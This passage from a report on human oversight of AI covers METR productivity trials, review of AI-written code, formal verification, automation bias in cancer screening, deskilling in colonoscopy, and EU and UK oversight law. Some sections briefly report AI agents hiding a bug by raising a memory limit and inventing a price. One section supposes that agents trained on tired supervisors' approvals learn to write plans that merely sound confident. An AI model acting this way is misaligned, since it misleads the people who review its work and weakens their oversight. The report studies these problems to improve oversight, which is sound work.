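If h is 120 minutes, a is 10 and p is 0.8, a 20-minute review brings the total to 10 + 20 + 24 = 54 minutes, less than half the time the task takes by hand. If the review takes 90 minutes, the total is 124 minutes and delegation wastes time, even though the system is right four times out of five.

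Delegation saves time when a + r + (1 − p)h < h, which simplifies to

r < ph − a.

Here the limit on review time is 86 minutes. Even a perfect system (p = 1) would raise it only to 110 minutes, so once a review takes nearly as long as the task, no improvement in the system's accuracy makes delegation worthwhile. The person has to either find a faster way to check the work or skip the review.

The formula assumes that the reviewer finds every error. The Microsoft studies suggest otherwise, so let d be the detection rate and H the cost of an error that gets through, measured in minutes of work to put it right. The expected cost becomes

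a + r + (1 − p)(dh + (1 − d)H).

The next table is based on a 20-minute review, the 54% detection rate, and the generous assumption that a person working by hand makes no mistakes.

| Cost of an undetected error | Delegate without review | Delegate with review | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 34 minutes | 54 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 8 hours | 106 minutes | 87 minutes | 120 minutes |
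| 20 hours | 250 minutes | 153 minutes | 120 minutes |

Review takes the least time overall only in the middle of this range, between roughly 5 and 14 hours. Below that, errors are quick enough to fix when they turn up. Above it, a reviewer who misses almost half of the errors is not reliable enough, and the person should do the task themselves or find a better check.

An expert should review faster and catch more, which favours delegation, but an expert also does the task faster. If h falls from 120 minutes to 40, delegation saves time only if the review takes less than 22 minutes. The people best able to check an AI system's work may therefore gain the least from delegating it.

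### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. The trial followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% interval, 2% to 39%).

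Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. To use the formula above, a developer needs a rough idea of how long reviewing and redoing the work takes, and these developers were wrong even about whether they had saved time. The 19% slowdown covers everything they did, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from review.

The tools dated from February to June 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. METR started a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include zero.

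METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, the kind on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

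In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People who overestimated the benefit in 2025 may still be doing so. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 overestimates, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-reports by giving everyone the same job, to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI. The task was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can run the program and time it.

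### What experienced reviewers catch

A developer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks with more than 20 years of experience kept a list of AI mistakes that needed correcting. Thoughtworks' *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) sorts the mistakes by how long they take to surface.

- Some code simply didn't work. The developer noticed at once, and anyone else would have too.
- Some fixes hid the problem. When a program ran out of memory while it was being built, the agent raised the memory limit without asking why the program needed so much. A colleague would have had to deal with the cause later.
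- Some code worked but would be hard to change. The agent rebuilt a component that already existed elsewhere, or wrote far more code than the job needed. These problems can take weeks or months to appear.

Experience mattered most for the last kind, but the developer thought that catching a misunderstood request took attention more than special skill with software. So a team might not need a senior engineer to check whether an app does what the customer asked, but it probably needs one to judge whether anyone will be able to maintain the app in two years.

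This is one person's experience with tools from early 2025, and current agents make fewer of these mistakes. The distinction is still useful because the mistakes that show up immediately are the easiest to catch without a human reader.

### Tests and proofs in place of reading

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Once written, it takes almost no effort to repeat, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so its detection rate doesn't fall as failures become rare. But tests check only the chosen inputs, and if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, it may have misunderstood the request in the same way both times.

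Formal verification requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, and a mathematical proof that the program does it for every input. A small program called a proof checker examines every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that nonsense in a language model's proof doesn't matter, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Unpredictable failures then waste computer time but do no other harm.

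Until recently, proving code correct took too much labor for all but a few projects. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day of expert work per line.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much that has changed. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The method builds on fuzz tests, which developers already use to feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and see whether it crashes:

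1. Take an existing fuzz test and turn it into a specification, which says that the program will not crash on any input up to a certain size.
2. Have Claude write a proof that the compiled program meets this specification.
3. Run the proof through the checker, and send Claude back to work if it fails.
4. If the program really can crash, no valid proof exists, so fix the bug first and then prove the corrected version.

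The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could not try them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way. The checker has verified the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

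The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, and it mostly concerns crashes and memory errors. A program that adds sales tax twice to every invoice doesn't crash, so it could pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such mistakes, called logic bugs, rarely set off the failures that automated tools look for. Catching this one requires a specification of what the tax should be.

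### Whether the specification is right

Someone therefore still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want. If a company forgets to mention discounts in the specification for its invoice program, Claude can prove that the program meets the specification even though it overcharges every customer with a discount.

Reviewing only the parts of a proof that people have to trust is a much smaller job than reading all of it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or about one line to review for every 250 lines of proof. Those 26,000 lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. An AI agent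 drafted the specifications under human guidance, and the provers then had to work with the approved version.

Those 26,000 lines need careful reading, since a mistake in them undermines everything built on them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from research on AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. One system received a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The system translated the claim but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a proof checker would accept a proof of it.

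Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying experts remain necessary, but they draw on other people's measurements. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements passed the checker, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original mathematics. In another, AI models wrote descriptions of real software that scored almost 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching what the software did. When researchers had AI models judge specifications, the models missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

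An expert reading a specification is also reviewing after the fact and can also miss things. A specification is easier to review than code because it is shorter and the expert doesn't have to reread it each time the AI rewrites the program. But the expert needs to understand both the formal language and the business. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write the proofs by hand. Far more could probably learn to read a specification, though nobody seems to have measured how many errors they would catch.

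Much AI work has no specification to check against. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had logs or random starting values available, which are needed to reproduce a run. An expert who doubts a result from a system with neither available may have to repeat the research, in which case r is at least as large as h.

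### Review when AI writes most of the code

At the leading AI companies, people now write very little code by hand. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025.

A developer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa suggests that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers will no longer have time to read any of the code, which could make it longer still.

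No leading lab appears to have published a full account of how its staff review all this code, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers got more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study with a compatible result, in which developers using AI wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software.

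Both results are what one would expect if code had become much easier to write but not to check. They don't prove that review is the bottleneck, because the teams that adopted AI fastest may differ from the others in other ways, and a new product also needs design, marketing and customers.

Some of the checking is also moving to AI. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software packages into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it can't establish that the code is correct when an AI wrote the mathematical model, the specification and the proof, and nobody has reviewed the model or the specification.

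The labs' progress suggests that, for at least some kinds of work, they can manage without reading everything their AI assistants produce. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks that a machine can check.

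A company that relies on a few people to review its most important code has to keep their skills up, because people who rarely write code may lose the ability to review it. Doctors have studied this problem more closely than programmers have.

### Why AI may need stronger evidence than a person

A learner driver who passes a written exam and an hour's drive with an examiner may then drive alone for decades. Ivan Gavran, in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, observes that current AI systems would easily pass the same exams, yet few people would trust them on that basis. Gavran doesn't consider this a double standard, because humans are fairly predictable. Someone who handles an ordinary junction well will probably handle the next one, so an examiner can learn a lot about a person from an hour of good driving. But an AI driver may fail where no human would have trouble.

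Gavran applies the same reasoning to code. A few tests are often enough for a human programmer's work because the reviewer knows where people tend to make mistakes and can see whether the tests cover those places. AI agents can make stranger mistakes, so the same tests are less reassuring. Gavran wants agents to supply far more tests or, better, a formal model of the program from which a computer can generate tests.

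The Microsoft studies offer some support. A participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." But the agent could plan a search well and still invent a price. The participant's reasoning is more sensible when applied to a colleague, who will usually read the prices correctly if they plan the search well.

However, not all AI mistakes are strange. The developer at Thoughtworks could list typical ones and had learned to look for them, and reviewers may get better at spotting them as they gain experience with a particular model. Human code may also need more scrutiny than it gets now, since some of the bugs that Claude found in the 123 libraries had gone unnoticed for years.

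The comparison with driving also leaves out an advantage of AI drivers. Every Waymo car runs the same software, so 271 million miles of driving, more than any person could drive, count as evidence about all of them. A coding agent's record is less useful to a reviewer, who can't tell from it whether the next program is one of the bad ones, so a person or another system has to check that program.

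## AI in cancer screening

Radiologists train for years to recognise cancer on scans, so screening is a good test of whether expertise protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. Screening has also produced the largest trial of AI for rationing expert attention, and some of the best data on whether working with AI weakens experts' own skills.

### Whether experience protects radiologists

In an early test, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

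| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the radiologists' automation bias but did not remove it. When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

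Every participant had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest, but that can't explain the gap between beginners and experts, because they all read the same mammograms.

A later study used a real commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Ten readers read mammograms unaided, then read them again with the tool six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers worked for the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71%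 without AI to 39% with it.

Eye tracking showed that on those 14 cases, the readers' eyes settled on 0.47 points a second without AI and 0.44 with it, a drop of about 6%. That seems too small to explain so many extra misses. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked anything there.

The AI also seems to have made readers less willing to call patients back in general. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. In one example, six of the ten readers flagged a healthy scan when working alone, but only two did after the AI had marked three areas on it. The AI's suspicion scores for those areas were at most 35%, which may have reassured the readers. This was a pilot study, and every reader worked without AI first, so something other than the AI could have changed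 between the two rounds.

Experience may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. An expert can inspect a spot the AI has marked and decide that it is harmless, but must search the whole scan to find something the AI has missed.

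Teaching doctors about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

In traditional screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify the scans that needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group:

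1. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10.
3. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Sánchez gives the figures for cancers found at screening and for workload.

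| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI. Since the AI group had fewer second readers, the extra cancers were presumably detected because the AI's marks and scores helped radiologists see where to look harder. Any automation bias from the marks didn't outweigh this benefit.

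The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, although the table suggests it did. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher than without it. It was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed that test.

The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Each group had about 53,000 women. Screening found roughly 74 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers might not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, but others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

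### Rationing the second reader

In MASAI, an expert reviewed every scan after the AI had processed it. This was not continuous supervision, because nobody watched the AI while it worked or had to react within seconds. The risk score determined only how much expert attention a scan received. The first invoice program suits a similar arrangement, in which the clerk concentrates on the handwritten pages, but in MASAI every scan still got at least one careful reading.

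This only works if the score ranks risk well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, found that an older version of the software, apparently the one MASAI used, rated 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening a 10, the top score.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, and two radiologists would find cancer in 50 of them. MASAI's workload reduction implies that about 1,160 of the scans would get a second reader. A score that ranks cancers this well would put about 44 of the 50 cancers among those 1,160 scans. A random score would put only about 6 there and leave the other 44 to a single reader.

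The study reports that the newer version had a discrimination of 0.93 between scans with and without cancer. In the Princeton tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence had a discrimination of only 0.57 on GAIA, so using it to decide which of the agent's answers experts should review would work much less well.

The weak point of the scheme is the low-risk group, which in the example contains 6 of the 50 cancers among 8,840 scans. The single reader is therefore looking for something extremely rare in scans the AI has already rated as less risky, and people tend to miss things under those conditions. The software also struggles with the cancers that radiologists miss, giving its top score to only 45% of interval cancers. The newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score to 93.5% but did no better on interval cancers.

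The trial suggests that these weaknesses did not make AI-supported screening worse overall than screening by two unaided readers, but it tested only one scoring system in one country. A programme with different software or patients should check how many cancers receive low scores before it removes any readers.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Experts who rely on AI every day may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

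*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

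The 19 doctors were hardly novices. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Although the centres assigned patients to AI or no AI by date, this analysis compares two periods. Anything else that changed around the same time could have caused the fall:

- The doctors were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. The later figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the true increase was probably larger.
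- The patients were different. Those in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained too.
- The doctors may have spent less time looking. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long they took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect detection.
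- Some of the early results may have been lucky. The fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. Unusually high rates tend to drop back whether or not anything has changed.

Another interpretation is that AI caused the fall but that the fall was not necessarily harmful. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted effort from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI is absent or wrong. The study didn't measure where the doctors' effort went. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost identical in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063),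 so the growths the doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Two later publications found no overall loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

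| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in these conditions.

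However, when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in detecting them.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, is closer to the Polish situation because only half of the examination units had AI. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that its team included developers of the AI. Doctors could also have improved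 for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and more of the larger adenomas, in the examinations without AI. The difference could also have arisen because more patients with cancer happened to be in the rooms without AI. The researchers had matched the two groups, but matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

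Together, these studies leave the Polish result plausible but unconfirmed. They also measured how well doctors find growths on their own, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply this worry to AI agents. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Supervising an agent takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
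2. People keep those abilities by using them.
3. An agent that does most of the work gives its supervisor fewer chances to use them.
4. The supervisor therefore gets worse at the job by doing it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer".

They add that newcomers who always work with an agent may never acquire the skills. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a tired supervisor approves plans because they sound confident, and a developer trains the next agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to write plans that sound confident. That would make careless approval even easier.

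The evidence for these claims varies in strength. There is direct evidence that even experts accept wrong output, and that people approve dangerous commands without reading them properly. The best data on lasting loss of skill come from colonoscopy, and they are mixed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that anyone became a worse supervisor. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, because nobody seems to have followed supervisors of AI agents for months and measured whether their detection rate fell.

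Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers and employers combine several remedies:

- **Deliberate friction.** Supervisors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before they approve an important action.
- **Rotation and breaks.** People alternate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and several people share long periods of supervision.
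- **Practice without AI.** Supervisors regularly do the underlying work themselves, so that they can still judge the result.
- **Checks on the supervisor.** If someone misses a planted error, the employer can give them a break, a different task or more training. Employers can also track whether people approve work faster as it gets more complex, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

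The British mammography study offers some indirect support for having readers record a judgement before they see the AI's marks. Readers working alone caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed, so an unaided first reading might have preserved many of those catches. It would also take more time, and readers could still change their minds after seeing the marks. Forcing readers to wait is less promising, since it did not help in the visual search experiments on rare targets.

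The Polish study casts doubt on rotation, because its doctors were already alternating between days with and without AI, yet their unaided detection fell. The Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI and showed no decline. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, but none of these studies compared doctors who had such practice with doctors who used AI all the time. Practice may need feedback on what the doctor missed, which an ordinary day without AI doesn't provide.

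Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents, in part because agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The improvement among some of the Japanese doctors suggests that people can adapt, at least to a tool that does one narrow job and shows them exactly where to look.

Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and records, which some people see as the solution, do help, but that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. The green ticks in the Microsoft studies may have encouraged too much trust in this way. Better displays also don't restore the attention of a supervisor who has been approving requests for six hours.

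The third view is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' approval can't replace oversight if users approve of the wrong things. Their reply is stronger for systems whose mistakes only a person can recognise than for programs that a proof checker can verify.

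## Legal duties of human oversight

Lawmakers have had to act before researchers settle how well people supervise AI, and two recent laws take nearly opposite approaches. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to assign people to oversee high-risk systems. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not count a car as self-driving if somebody has to watch it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

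High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to:

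- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Without authority, a clerk who spots a wrong decision can't override it. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

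These duties don't generally amount to continuous expert supervision. People must be able to monitor and stop the system, but neither article requires anyone to watch it every moment. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and deployers can organise it as they like. They might review every output before using it, or check samples and respond to alarms. If a system could do serious harm within seconds, "commensurate" oversight might well mean constant watching.

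The Act doesn't require overseers to be experts either, only to have the "necessary" competence, which depends on the task. Someone overseeing an AI that reads scans may need to be a radiologist, but checking that a form is complete doesn't take that kind of training.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

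The AI Act's requirement on automation bias looks weak, because awareness of the bias does little to prevent it. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in a day.

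Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to measure one. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who misses most failures isn't overseeing the system "effectively", but no court can have tested that argument because the duties don't apply yet. Most were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days before that date postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

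### How Britain decides that a car drives itself

A car passes the British Act's "self-driving test" if one of its features can drive it autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), part of the official notes to the Act, confirms that a car fails if it needs a person to monitor it for safety. Tesla's supervised driving software therefore can't pass while its drivers have to watch the road.

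Authorisation works as follows:

1. The Secretary of State (the government minister responsible) assesses the feature against the test, guided by a published statement of safety principles.
2. The authorisation specifies where and when the feature may drive, which might be only on motorways in daylight. It also says whether the car needs a person on board who can take over.
3. A company becomes the "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard of the test. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent.
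4. The authorisation takes effect when the minister enters it in a public register that names the company.

The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car commits even one traffic infraction.

### The user-in-charge and the transition demand

If the car needs a person who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. They must be in the car and in a position to control it, but not controlling it. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), they generally commit no offence through the way the car drives, so they can stop watching the road.

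Users-in-charge still count as the driver for other purposes. The immunity doesn't cover being drunk or unlicensed, leaving the car parked illegally or failing to pay a toll. It is less clear whether they may use a handheld phone, and the Act lets ministers change or clarify how older traffic laws apply to them.

When the car can't continue by itself, perhaps because its motorway exit is coming up, it issues a transition demand. This tells the user to take control before a set period ends. The minister must impose requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

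- any legal user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another signal when the period ends
- the car copes safely if the user never responds.

Uber's test car would have failed the second requirement because it sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The Act itself doesn't set a minimum number of seconds. Google knew of a study in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, so a period long enough for most drivers could be too short for others.

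The user's immunity stops when the period ends, with an exception if the car then fails to meet the requirement to cope safely with a user who hasn't responded. For example, if the car should have pulled over but swerved into another lane, the user would not be guilty of an offence that resulted from the swerve.

A user who relies on the immunity in court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period hadn't ended. They would probably need the car's records to do so. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share data, but it doesn't guarantee that a defendant will get those records.

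### How responsibility passes to a company

Regulated companies assume liability for how an automated vehicle drives, according to the notes' *Legal background* (2024). The self-driving entity faces civil sanctions if the car breaks the rules. The insurer first pays anyone the car injures and then recovers the money, as Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self driving cars* (2024) explains.

Some cars, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge. These need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act doesn't specify how, so an operator could attend to a car only when it signals for help, as Waymo's remote staff do. Using a car with neither a person able to take control nor a licensed operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

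None of this protects British motorists yet. The rules on authorisation are not in force, and the minister can't authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026 and accepted comments until September 9, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it should receive the final version in 2027. The government still has to settle the details of authorisation and the rules for handing control back, according to its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

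Driverless taxis may arrive sooner, under a separate permit scheme. The national government issues the permits, but a service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Companies were testing cars there and aimed to carry passengers by the end of 2026. No service had started by October, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee behind that report was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London.

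The draft principles require a car to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is a higher standard than that of the average driver. The draft's criteria are behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The consultation paper argues that cars that behave this way will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers.

Gavran warned against this inference because an AI driver could drive perfectly in the test and still fail where no human would. The government also plans to monitor safety data after cars go on sale and to assess the fleet's performance every year. If a car's reliability is uneven, those checks may reveal more than the test, although they will reveal some faults only after somebody has been hurt.

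### One failure rate under both laws

Suppose a European lender uses an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications. If the system is right 99% of the time, about 100 decisions will be wrong, and it will give no sign of which ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, covers this use. It doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval law.

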